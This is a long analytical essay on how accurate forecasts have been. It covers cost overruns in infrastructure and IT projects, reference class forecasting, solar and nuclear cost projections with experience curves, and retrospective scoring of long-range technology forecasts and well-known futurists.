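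About 11% of the projects cost more than twice their forecast. Above that level, the fitted probability that a project costs more than $x$ times its forecast falls to 41% of its previous value each time $x$ doubles. On this curve, about 4% of all projects cost more than four times their forecast and 0.7% more than sixteen times. With a normal distribution, the probability would fall much faster, and huge overruns would be practically impossible. The projects that cost more than twice their forecast cost 8.7 times their forecast on average, so about a tenth of the projects accounts for about half of the mean ratio of cost to forecast.

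This makes it expensive to buy safety with a larger budget. The fitted curve implies the following budgets for a single project:

| Accepted risk of overrun | Budget needed, as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 12 |

Halving the risk of exceeding the budget always means multiplying the budget by 1.7. Projects that exceed even a budget of 3.6 times the forecast end up at about 15 times the forecast on average.

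The tail also makes past averages unreliable. On the fitted curve the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so one new extreme overrun can noticeably shift the average of a large sample. Spreading the risk over many projects also helps less than usual. With ordinary errors, the random error in the average cost of 100 independent projects is a tenth of the error for one project, but with this tail it is about a third.

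For some of the most extreme overruns, the fitted tail is so fat that even the mean is infinite. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average overrun of IT projects "does not exist". This goes too far as advice for budgeting, because no buyer has unlimited money and somebody will eventually stop the project. The fit in that range is also based on only about a hundred cases. Still, the fat tail and the omission of cancelled projects from the sample are both good reasons to suspect that 1.8 is too low.

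Delays were less extreme than cost overruns. Their distribution across the 962 projects with schedule data also had a power-law tail, but a thinner one with a finite variance.

Flyvbjerg's group thinks the disasters come from links between the parts of a system, since a fault in one component can force changes in all the components that depend on it. The researchers simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. About half of the components had no links, while one had links to 75 others. In every project a randomly chosen component went over budget, and the overrun spread along the links. The simulated overruns had a power-law tail with a slope similar to that of the real one. But the simulated tail began at 29 times the budget, while the real one began at twice the budget, and a model in which something always goes wrong cannot explain why about half of real projects stay within budget.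 The simulation shows that links could cause the disasters, but it is weak evidence that they do.

### First-of-a-kind plants

Some large overruns are easier to predict. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), examined 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in North America, most of which used some technology untried at commercial scale. Companies usually assumed that an estimate from the research stage would be within 40% of the final cost, above or below. In fact, these estimates averaged 49% of the final cost, while those made after detailed engineering was complete averaged 93%.

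The companies tended to blame inflation, new regulations, bad weather and changes to what the plant was meant to produce. These factors together explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate. The RAND researchers used the features of each plant to explain the rest, with 106 estimates for 40 plants:

$$\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{final cost}} = 1.122 - 0.0030N - 0.021I - 0.011S + 0.0011D - kU$$

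$N$ is the percentage of the cost spent on commercially unproven technology. $I$ is a rating, from 0 to 5, of the trouble engineers had with impurities during development, and $S$ is the number of steps in the process. $D$ is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as land, that the estimate includes. $U$ measures how much the company has yet to settle about the site and the engineering, from 2 (almost nothing) to 8 (everything). The last coefficient, $k$, is 0.040 for a process that has worked at or near commercial scale and 0.064 for one still in research and development.

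Suppose two plants have six steps each, and both are estimated early ($U = 6$) with one of the three forgettable items included. The first uses only proven technology and has no trouble with impurities. The formula predicts that its estimate will be 85% of the final cost, an overrun of about 18%. In the second, half of the cost is for new technology still in development, and the impurity problems rate a 3. The formula predicts that its estimate will be 50% of the final cost, so the plant will cost twice as much as forecast.

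The plants also produced less than their designers had promised. Financial plans usually assumed output of 85% to 95% of design capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants with production data had not reached 85% in the second half of their first year. Almost a quarter produced less than half of their design capacity. Plants performed worse if they had more untried steps, handled solids or had had trouble with waste during development. They performed better when engineers could base their calculations of heat and material flows on data from earlier plants. Plant size made no difference.

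A capability shortfall of this kind can hurt a project as much as a cost overrun. In RAND's example of a shale-oil plant, the owners could earn a 15% return by selling oil at under $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85% of capacity. If it ran at 50%, they would need more than $60 a barrel to earn the same return.

RAND's cost formula accounts for 83% of the variation in the accuracy of the estimates, but the researchers fitted it to these plants and did not test it on new ones. Hindsight may also have skewed some of the inputs, because the companies rated their development problems after they knew how the plant had turned out. Merrow and colleagues themselves advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own past projects. The safest conclusion is that early estimates were worst for the plants whose technology and site the estimators knew least about.

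### Reference class forecasting, step by step

RAND's method needs detailed data on each plant. Flyvbjerg's needs only the forecast and final costs of similar projects. He developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy, and it goes as follows:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one. The class has to be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be relevant. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding enough projects with valid data the hardest part.
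2. Divide each project's final cost by its forecast, and put the ratios in order.
3. Decide what risk of going over budget is acceptable.
4. Find the ratio that only this share of past projects exceeded, and multiply the new estimate by it.

In symbols, if $F(x)$ is the share of past projects with a ratio of at most $x$, and $r$ is the accepted risk, then

$$\text{budget} = \text{estimate} \times F^{-1}(1 - r)$$

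The percentage this adds to the estimate is called the uplift. For British railways, *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives an uplift of 40% at a 50% risk of overrun and 68% at a 10% risk. If planners expect a new line to cost £500 million, a government willing to accept a 50% risk should set aside £700 million, while one that wants only a 10% risk should set aside £840 million for the same line.

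Britain's Treasury and Department for Transport require planners to add uplifts derived from reference class forecasts, according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*. Researchers have also applied the method abroad, for example in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017).

The uplifts are less precise than they look. The rail curve in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) rests on 46 projects, so the uplift for a 10% risk of overrun depends on the worst five or so. The choice of acceptable risk can matter even more than the data. For computer projects, the uplift at a 50% risk would be zero, because the median project was on budget. A government that added no uplift to hundreds of projects would still spend far more than planned, since the average project cost 1.8 times its forecast.

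Planners may also believe that their own project is safer than the rest of the class and deserves a smaller uplift. The Edinburgh report warns that reducing the uplift without objective evidence reintroduces optimism. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes a longer version of the method, in which the forecaster guesses where the project falls among the past outcomes and then moves that guess back towards the average, because it will probably be too hopeful.

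### Did corrected forecasts do better?

The evidence that corrected forecasts are more accurate is thin. *Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition* (Ellis, 2026), a US Naval Postgraduate School report, cites a finding by Park that average overruns in Britain fell from 38% to 5% after the government made the method compulsory. If true, this is a large improvement, but raising every budget by 31% would produce the same fall even if the projects cost as much as before, because 1.38 divided by 1.31 is about 1.05.

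This would still be a success at removing bias, but it would not show that planners had become better at telling cheap projects from expensive ones. A uniform uplift, like the correction in Buehler's experiment, does not sharpen individual forecasts, and it cannot change which of two railways looks cheaper.

The fall from 38% to 5% also does not show what would have happened without the method. Other reforms could have helped, and bigger budgets may raise costs, since a manager with money left has less reason to economise.

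A better test would calculate uplifts from older projects and apply them to newer ones. There is some reason to expect the older uplifts to be roughly right on average, because Flyvbjerg and Bester found no improvement in forecasts over 86 years. But an average uplift can be badly wrong for a particular country. Eliasson's Swedish projects cost only 4% more than the estimates at approval. If those estimates had been raised by 24%, the average overrun for roads, the projects would have come in 16% under budget, and the correction would have turned a small optimistic bias into a larger pessimistic one.

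### Scope changes and the baseline

Flyvbjerg's critics object to how he explains overruns and how he measures them. According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui distinguish two schools. One, which they associate with Flyvbjerg, explains overruns by psychology and deception. The other holds that projects cost more because their scope changes as they develop. Love gives more weight to a project's content and the decisions that shape it than to the biases of the people involved.

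Scope changes are also part of the dispute over the baseline. Politicians approved design changes to the Great Belt link between Danish islands and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden, partly to protect the environment. The links' managers wanted to use a baseline set after those changes, according to *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013). Flyvbjerg's team replied that the international standard is to use the decision to build as the baseline.

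Dutch data show how much the choice of baseline matters. Estimated costs rose by an average of 19.7% between the decision to build and the start of construction, according to *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013). During construction, costs came in 4.5% below the estimate. The forecasts therefore look optimistic when measured from the decision to build, but slightly pessimistic when measured from the start of construction. The paper suggests that large scope changes or difficult political decisions caused the early increases, which supports Love's explanation.

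The critics are probably right about much of the cause of the overruns, but this does not justify the original forecasts. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) treats scope changes as a foreseeable risk that estimates should cover, much like upgrades to weapons. That is persuasive for common changes, such as a safer crossing or a quieter road surface, but less so when a new government doubles the length of the line.

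RAND's study of process plants suggests that part of the dispute is about what counts as a change of scope. RAND counted one only when the owner chose a different capacity or product, which affected 9 of the 106 estimates. If engineers discovered that the process needed an extra cleaning step, RAND treated the added cost as an estimating error. With a broader definition, scope changes would have explained far more of the overruns.

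### Which projects get into the sample

Flyvbjerg's projects may also not be typical. He and his colleagues could use only projects with available data, and auditors and academics have more reason to write about a project that went wrong. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that the data probably understate overruns, because well-managed organisations keep better records and badly performing ones often refuse to release theirs.

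Records from individual countries do not fit this reply very well. Eliasson's overrun figure for Swedish roads and railways is 4%, while the average in Flyvbjerg's older sample is 22.4% for European roads alone. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites a study by Odeck with an average of 7.9%. Sweden may forecast better than most countries, so these figures do not prove that the international sample is biased, but they make it hard to believe that the sample understates overruns everywhere.

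Flyvbjerg and Bester also accept that choosing projects with favourable estimates may have added to the overruns. This does little to weaken the uplifts, because an uplift for approved railways already includes this effect, as long as governments keep choosing railways in the same way.

Where national records differ this much, a planner would do better to use projects from her own country, though she would have fewer to draw on. Flyvbjerg's reference class for roads has 172 projects, so the uplift for a 10% risk depends on about seventeen of them. With only 30 past projects, it would depend on three.

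## Energy technologies: solar power beat its forecasts and nuclear power missed them

Long-range cost forecasts can also be too pessimistic, and solar power is the clearest case. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a solar module (the panel without mounting or wiring) cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. Nuclear power came onto the market at about the same time as solar power, and the cost of its electricity in the United States has since roughly doubled or tripled. Forecasters badly overestimated the future cost of solar power and badly underestimated that of nuclear power.

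### Solar costs fell faster than the models allowed

Many climate policies rest on integrated assessment models, large computer models of the economy and the climate. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams for the cost of a solar system between 2010 and 2020. The average projection had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

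Over ten years, a cost that falls by 2.6% a year drops to 77% of its starting level, while one that falls by 15% a year drops to 20%. The overrun ratio for the average projection was therefore about 0.26, and even a projection of 6% a year would have had a ratio of 0.37. The projections start in 2010 but were made later, so the teams already had some of the actual cost data.

Modellers call these numbers projections rather than forecasts because each depends on an assumed policy. But solar costs were far too high even in the scenarios that Way and his co-authors picked out as having the strictest climate policies and the fastest innovation. Solar costs were also far too high in the projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

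The modellers knew about the experience curve, and many of them used it. They also added a floor below which costs could not fall and a limit on how fast installations could grow, because a model in which building panels makes them cheaper will otherwise project absurdly fast construction. But both constraints can only make solar look more expensive, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors.

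Because costs fall as output grows, the growth limit also makes forecasts underestimate how fast costs will fall. Solar output grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years. If costs fall by 10% a year at that pace, each doubling of output cuts costs by about 18%. A modeller who gets the 18% exactly right but limits growth to 15% a year will forecast that costs fall by only 4% a year, rather than 10%.

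Way's group reports that the IEA and the modelling teams systematically underestimated how much solar, wind and battery capacity people would install. *Clean technology cost projections* describes many projections for solar and batteries as still too pessimistic. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) says energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

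### Experts against trend lines

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests whether experts forecast costs better than simple formulas do. The expert forecasts came from structured surveys, and the others came from four statistical models that extended the past fall in costs either over time or over cumulative output. The paper compares forecasts made from various past years with actual 2019 costs for nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water).

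CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* reports that the central forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' forecasts were closer than the experts', also for five of the six, and the models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often. More generally, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give.

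This is good evidence of pessimism, though it covers ten years at most. The technologies also share markets and policies, so the five misses are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Meng and her co-authors think climate policies and market changes sped up progress in ways that neither method captured. They also warn, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, against concluding that models beat experts in general.

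Wind power forecasts show how quickly the error can change direction. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost half of what experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Between 2015 and 2020, onshore wind costs fell two to four times as fast per doubling of output as their long-run trend. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* calls this a historical anomaly.

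By 2023 developers in Britain and the United States were cancelling offshore wind projects. Clean Air Task Force (2023), an American environmental group, blamed planners for sticking too rigidly to particular forecasts. A forecaster who saw that the 2015 forecasts were too pessimistic, and corrected for this by extrapolating the recent fall in costs, would have been too optimistic.

### How to forecast from past costs

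Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to some past year and then forecasting the years that followed. The experience curve, or Wright's law, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast badly.

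The two laws perform alike because cumulative output usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as $e^{-at}$ while output $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then

$$C \propto x^{-a/g}$$

which is an experience curve. Using both laws is therefore little protection against error. In the tests in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

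Farmer and Lafond worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with a trend:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and $n$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. A forecaster estimates $\mu$ from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of her error is

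$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term is the error from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second is the error from misestimating the trend, which grows with each year ahead. With five years of data, a one-year forecast typically misses by 1.1 times a normal yearly shock, and a twenty-year forecast by 10 times. With 33 years of data, the twenty-year miss falls to 5.7 times.

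To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but were larger than predicted. The model fit well once it let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts had no detectable bias. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, so the forecasts were slightly optimistic, but few technologies have records that long.

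Their forecast for solar modules starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. Over the previous 33 years $\mu$ was −0.10 and $K$ was 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is

$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 17} \approx \$0.15$$

With the carry-over included, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the price is about 1.03. That gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the 2030 price will be between $0.05 and $0.42, an eightfold range despite a steady 33-year trend. It also gives a 5% chance that modules will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, compared with about 1% if the shocks were independent.

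Published tests of the experience curve make it look somewhat more useful than it is. When Way and his colleagues tested it on past data for solar and wind, they used the output that producers later achieved. A real forecaster has to predict output as well, and the experts got solar output wrong. Even so, a forecast published in 2010 used the plain experience curve to predict the cost of solar in 2020, and according to Way's group it was far more accurate than any projection the IEA or the modelling teams made at the time.

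### The nuclear record

Forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, according to work by Cooper (2009) that Farmer and Lafond cite. The average solar projection missed by a slightly larger factor in the other direction, with projected costs almost four times too high.

Recent nuclear plants have also run late and over budget. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were supposed to cost about $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. They cost more than $30 billion and opened in 2023 and 2024. In France, the state-owned utility EDF planned to build the Flamanville 3 reactor for €3.3 billion (in 2005 prices) and open it in 2012. In 2022, EDF estimated the construction cost at €13.2 billion (in 2015 prices), and the reactor was connected to the grid in December 2024. Inflation explains only a small part of the cost increase.

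Flamanville cost about €8,000 per kilowatt. The IEA has assumed $4,013 per kilowatt for a new French reactor of the same size, according to *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables?* (2023). Later reactors of the same design might well cost less than the first, but halving the cost would be a lot to expect.

The British reactors at Hinkley Point have also slipped on dates and prices. Farmer and Lafond wrote in 2015 that the plant was due to open in 2023, but it had still not opened by 2026. The agreed price for its electricity was about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost three times an old US Department of Energy target of 5 cents.

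South Korea may be an exception to the rise in reactor costs. The IEA assumes a new Korean reactor will cost $2,157 per kilowatt, about half the French figure, and the country's reported construction costs fell as it repeated a standard design. Critics object that these figures come from the Korean nuclear industry and haven't been independently audited. If the figures are right, reactor costs don't have to rise, and forecasters went wrong elsewhere by assuming conditions like South Korea's.

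Forecasters still expect nuclear power to become much cheaper to build. *Can They Compete?* (2024) reports that energy models project that nuclear construction costs will fall to $5,000 or even $2,000 per kilowatt in the coming decades. Those savings depend on the learning rate (the percentage drop in cost each time cumulative capacity doubles), and published rates for nuclear range from 2% to 15%.

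Suppose the first reactor of a new design costs $10,000 per kilowatt and its builders want to reach $5,000. At a 15% learning rate, they need 4.3 doublings of the number built, or about 19 reactors. At 2%, they need 34 doublings, or about 20 billion reactors. A forecaster can therefore make the target look easy or impossible by choosing a different rate from the published range.

### Why the two technologies diverged

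The most popular explanation is unit size. A 1.6-gigawatt reactor has the capacity of four million 400-watt panels, so manufacturers double their cumulative output about 22 times between the first panel and one reactor's worth of capacity. They can correct a bad design within months, while a nuclear builder may wait ten years to find out whether a change worked. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that small units also need less capital and carry less risk for each buyer, which helps them spread faster.

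Plant size alone probably doesn't explain the difference between solar and nuclear power. Concentrated solar power plants, which use fields of mirrors to heat a fluid, are usually large, yet their costs fell by about 7% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. Each plant uses thousands of identical mirrors, so repeating the same part may matter more than the size of the finished plant.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much they had to be customised for each buyer. The researchers then turned the answers into learning rates. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. Experts therefore seem better at judging a design than at guessing its future price. But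 the researchers ran this check after the fact, and all three technologies had become cheaper, so it is weak evidence of whether the method would have predicted nuclear power's rising costs.

Learning also has to pass from one producer to another. *The structure of technological learning* shows that the same learning rate for electrolysers can produce very different forecasts, depending on whether the forecaster assumes that producers share experience across regions and designs. Adding up all the world's reactors assumes that builders in France learn from a plant in Korea. Where each country has its own designs, suppliers and regulator, most of that experience may not carry over. This would fit the Korean figures, since Korea kept repeating one design at home.

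Regulation accounts for part of the rise in nuclear costs. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money and has affected the prices of both coal and nuclear power. A later reactor is then a different product from an early one, much as a later F-16 is a heavier aircraft. Regulation explains the rise in costs better than it excuses the forecasts, because new safety rules, like weapons upgrades, were common enough to expect. Policy also pushed solar costs down faster than forecasters expected.

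The source of the forecast probably matters too. Farmer and Lafond cite the American nuclear forecasts while warning that experts can be biased by vested interests and by copying each other. The optimizer's curse could also have made the estimates for approved reactors too low, because a reactor is more likely to be approved if its cost has been underestimated. The teams behind the solar projections weren't selling power stations, which could explain why they weren't optimistic. It doesn't explain why they were far too pessimistic, since forecasters with nothing to gain should be right on average. The cost floors and growth limits they assumed are a better explanation.

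### Was solar picked because it succeeded?

A sceptic can object that solar is famous because it became cheap, and that someone who picked a disappointing technology instead would find optimistic forecasts. The hindcasts have the same selection problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13, including nuclear power, that had shown no statistically significant fall in cost over the whole record. Way and his co-authors say that the costs of most technologies stay roughly constant, and that carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

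The hindcasts therefore show how well a trend continues among technologies already known to have improved, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which those would be. Nagy's group also needed at least ten years of unbroken data on both costs and production, which a technology that failed early would rarely have. The error ranges are probably too narrow for a young technology that could still stall, and the solar record is not evidence that cost forecasts are generally too pessimistic.

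But forecasters projecting solar costs for 2010 to 2020 had public data showing that module costs had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. If system costs had fallen at that rate, they would have ended the decade at 35% of their 2010 level. A forecast based on that rate would still have been too pessimistic, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of almost four. The nuclear series that Farmer and Lafond dropped had a clear upward trend, so extending it would at least have predicted rising costs.

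Nobody has yet sold electricity from fusion, so it has no record of this kind, and forecasters have to take its learning rate from elsewhere. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) calculated the learning rates implied by published fusion cost projections and judged them infeasible compared with the rates that builders of ordinary nuclear plants have achieved.

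## Technology forecasts made ten to thirty-three years ahead

Fusion forecasters also have to predict whether the technology will exist at all by a given date. Researchers have checked several sets of old forecasts of this kind, some made 33 years ahead. They report success rates from 14% to 76%, and much of that gap comes from what each study counted as a success.

### What counted as a success

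Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether forecasters got the date right. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did. The more distant forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors, up to six years for a twenty-year forecast.

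*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated a 1967 list of 100 technical innovations. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener had thought each of them very likely by 2000. The ratings ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. According to Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. The best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

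The highest figure, an average score of 0.76 out of 1, comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements predicting military technology, nearly all for 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 assessments in total. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

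A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, in at least one technologically developed country, the technology had passed its tests as a complete prototype, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. A 1996 prediction that armies would have a robot scout in 2020 would have a horizon of 24 years, so the rule used by Fye and colleagues would allow an error of about seven years either way.

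| A robot scout passes its tests in | Within 30% of the horizon | Available by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Failure | Success |
| 2018 | Success | Success |
| 2025 | Success | Failure |

A forecaster who always named very late dates would score badly under the first rule and very well under the second. The 14% and the 76% are therefore poor evidence that military forecasters are better than others.

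Kott and Perconti chose prototypes because whether an army buys a weapon depends on wars and politics. That choice makes sense for a manager deciding which research to fund, but a prototype can exist for years without the weapon programme meeting its promised deliveries and prices.

They also left out statements too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, so a forecast that some technology might be possible if research went well became a forecast that it would be available. A forecaster could therefore be marked wrong for a claim he never made, or get full credit for a guess he had hedged.

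Even within one study, the success rate depends on what counts as a correct forecast. Of the 81 statements, 73% were more than half true and 81% were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% pointed to a promising direction of research. By that measure, a forecast of a technology still in development in 2020 counts as a success, even if the technology arrives decades late.

### When the checker rewords the forecast

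Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), written for Open Philanthropy, set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts using a method modelled on that of Fye's team. The method needs a date for every event, so Mullins read "X will be true in year Y" as "X will first occur in about year Y". Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives examples where this reading works very badly.

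A 1975 forecast specified which antennas three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Mullins recorded an error of 13 years, although the forecast gave no installation date.

A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 in work at 55.2% in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was about three percentage points too low. Mullins instead judged the forecast by when the share first reached 55%, which was in 1985, five years before the forecast date. The rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years, so this fairly good forecast was counted as a failure.

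Some forecasts have no date of this kind. One was that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and Mullins gave many forecasts like it a timing error of zero. Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

### Computing forecasts did best

Although the studies used different rules to judge forecasts, forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others in each of them. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, and 0.65 for 43 about physical ones, such as weapons, armour and vehicles. Statements about sensing scored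 0.95, while those about weapons aimed at visible targets scored 0.50. In Fye and colleagues' data, forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than the rest.

Albright's explanation is that computing had long trends of rising capability and falling cost, which a forecaster could already see in 1967. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today, but as with solar panels, nobody knows in advance which trends will last.

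Travel speed also looked like a sustained trend. In *Future Shock* (1970), the futurist Alvin Toffler pointed out that the top speed of human travel had risen from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958, and to 18,000 in orbit soon afterwards. The software engineer Dan Luu, who has graded the predictions of well-known futurists, says Toffler had a knack for picking trends just before they stopped.

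The economist John Kay similarly argues that someone in the 1960s who extended the past pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Albright's advice would therefore have worked for computers, but a forecaster in 1967 would have needed a reason to trust the trend in computing over the others.

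### Why old forecasts teach so little

Kahn and Wiener's list is unusual because we can estimate how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts, which is ambiguous. But they also separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply chances between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 a chance above 83%. If so, they were far too confident outside computing but close to well calibrated in computing, where 80% of their forecasts were right.

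Nobody can do this calculation for most old forecasts, because they come with no probabilities. This is one of seven reasons Open Philanthropy gives for why we can learn little from such records. Two others are vague wording and missing data. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000 is more precise, but Mullins's two sources had no figures for exactly that year.

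The lack of a baseline is probably a bigger problem. Anyone can get a high success rate by predicting easy things, and one of the best-rated forecasts on the 1967 list was that lasers would have "multiple applications". To judge whether 45% or 76% is impressive, we would need to know how a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have done on the same questions at the time.

In 1981 a group considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right by 2011. Tossing a coin for each development would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. The result suggests some skill, but chance is a weak benchmark because some of the developments may have been obviously likely or unlikely.

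Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. When one method does better than another, the cause is usually unclear. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but forecasters tend to use them where they have good data, so those questions may have been easier.

The last of the seven reasons is that past forecasters may have differed from today's in their methods and questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of experts avoids most of the other problems, and its results are less discouraging than people often suggest. The experts' stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 for longer ones. But the longer forecasts mostly covered three to five years and were about politics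 and economics, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of technology thirty years ahead.

### Grading famous futurists

Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and counted a prediction as right only if it had come true as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts of accelerating progress, scored 7%, with four of 59 predictions right. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu could not score most of the others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

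An article by one of Kurzweil's business partners had credited him with 86% accuracy, citing the same list of predictions that Luu graded. The article counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Those 12 explain only a small part of the gap between the article's score and Luu's, so most of the disagreement must be about what counts as coming true.

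For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% on predictions from 2004, mostly five to ten years ahead, and the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu thinks the better predictors, apart from Caplan, did well because they knew their subjects in depth. This is plausible, but he admits he chose them partly for their good records. Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims, and he can win those bets without foreseeing anything new.

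Luu was partly replying to Karnofsky (2022), *The track record of futurists seems fine*, which had reached a more positive conclusion. Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to collect and score predictions from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having been right. Of the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, many of whose predictions were detailed and not obvious at the time.

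Luu objects that Karnofsky's percentages leave out Arb's middle category, which covered ambiguous cases and near misses. If 40 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, leaving out the near misses gives a score of 50%, while counting them as misses gives 40%. Luu would also have refused to grade some of the predictions that Arb marked as right, such as one that something "may well" happen. He still accepts that the three writers did significantly better than the futurists he graded.

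The two also disagree about 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, which volunteers rated from true to false. According to Luu, Karnofsky's figure of 12% true comes from adding up all the individual ratings. If one first averages the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 (about 3%) round to "true".

Strict graders can also mark correct forecasts as wrong. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay complained that the study had marked Heinlein's forecast as incorrect.

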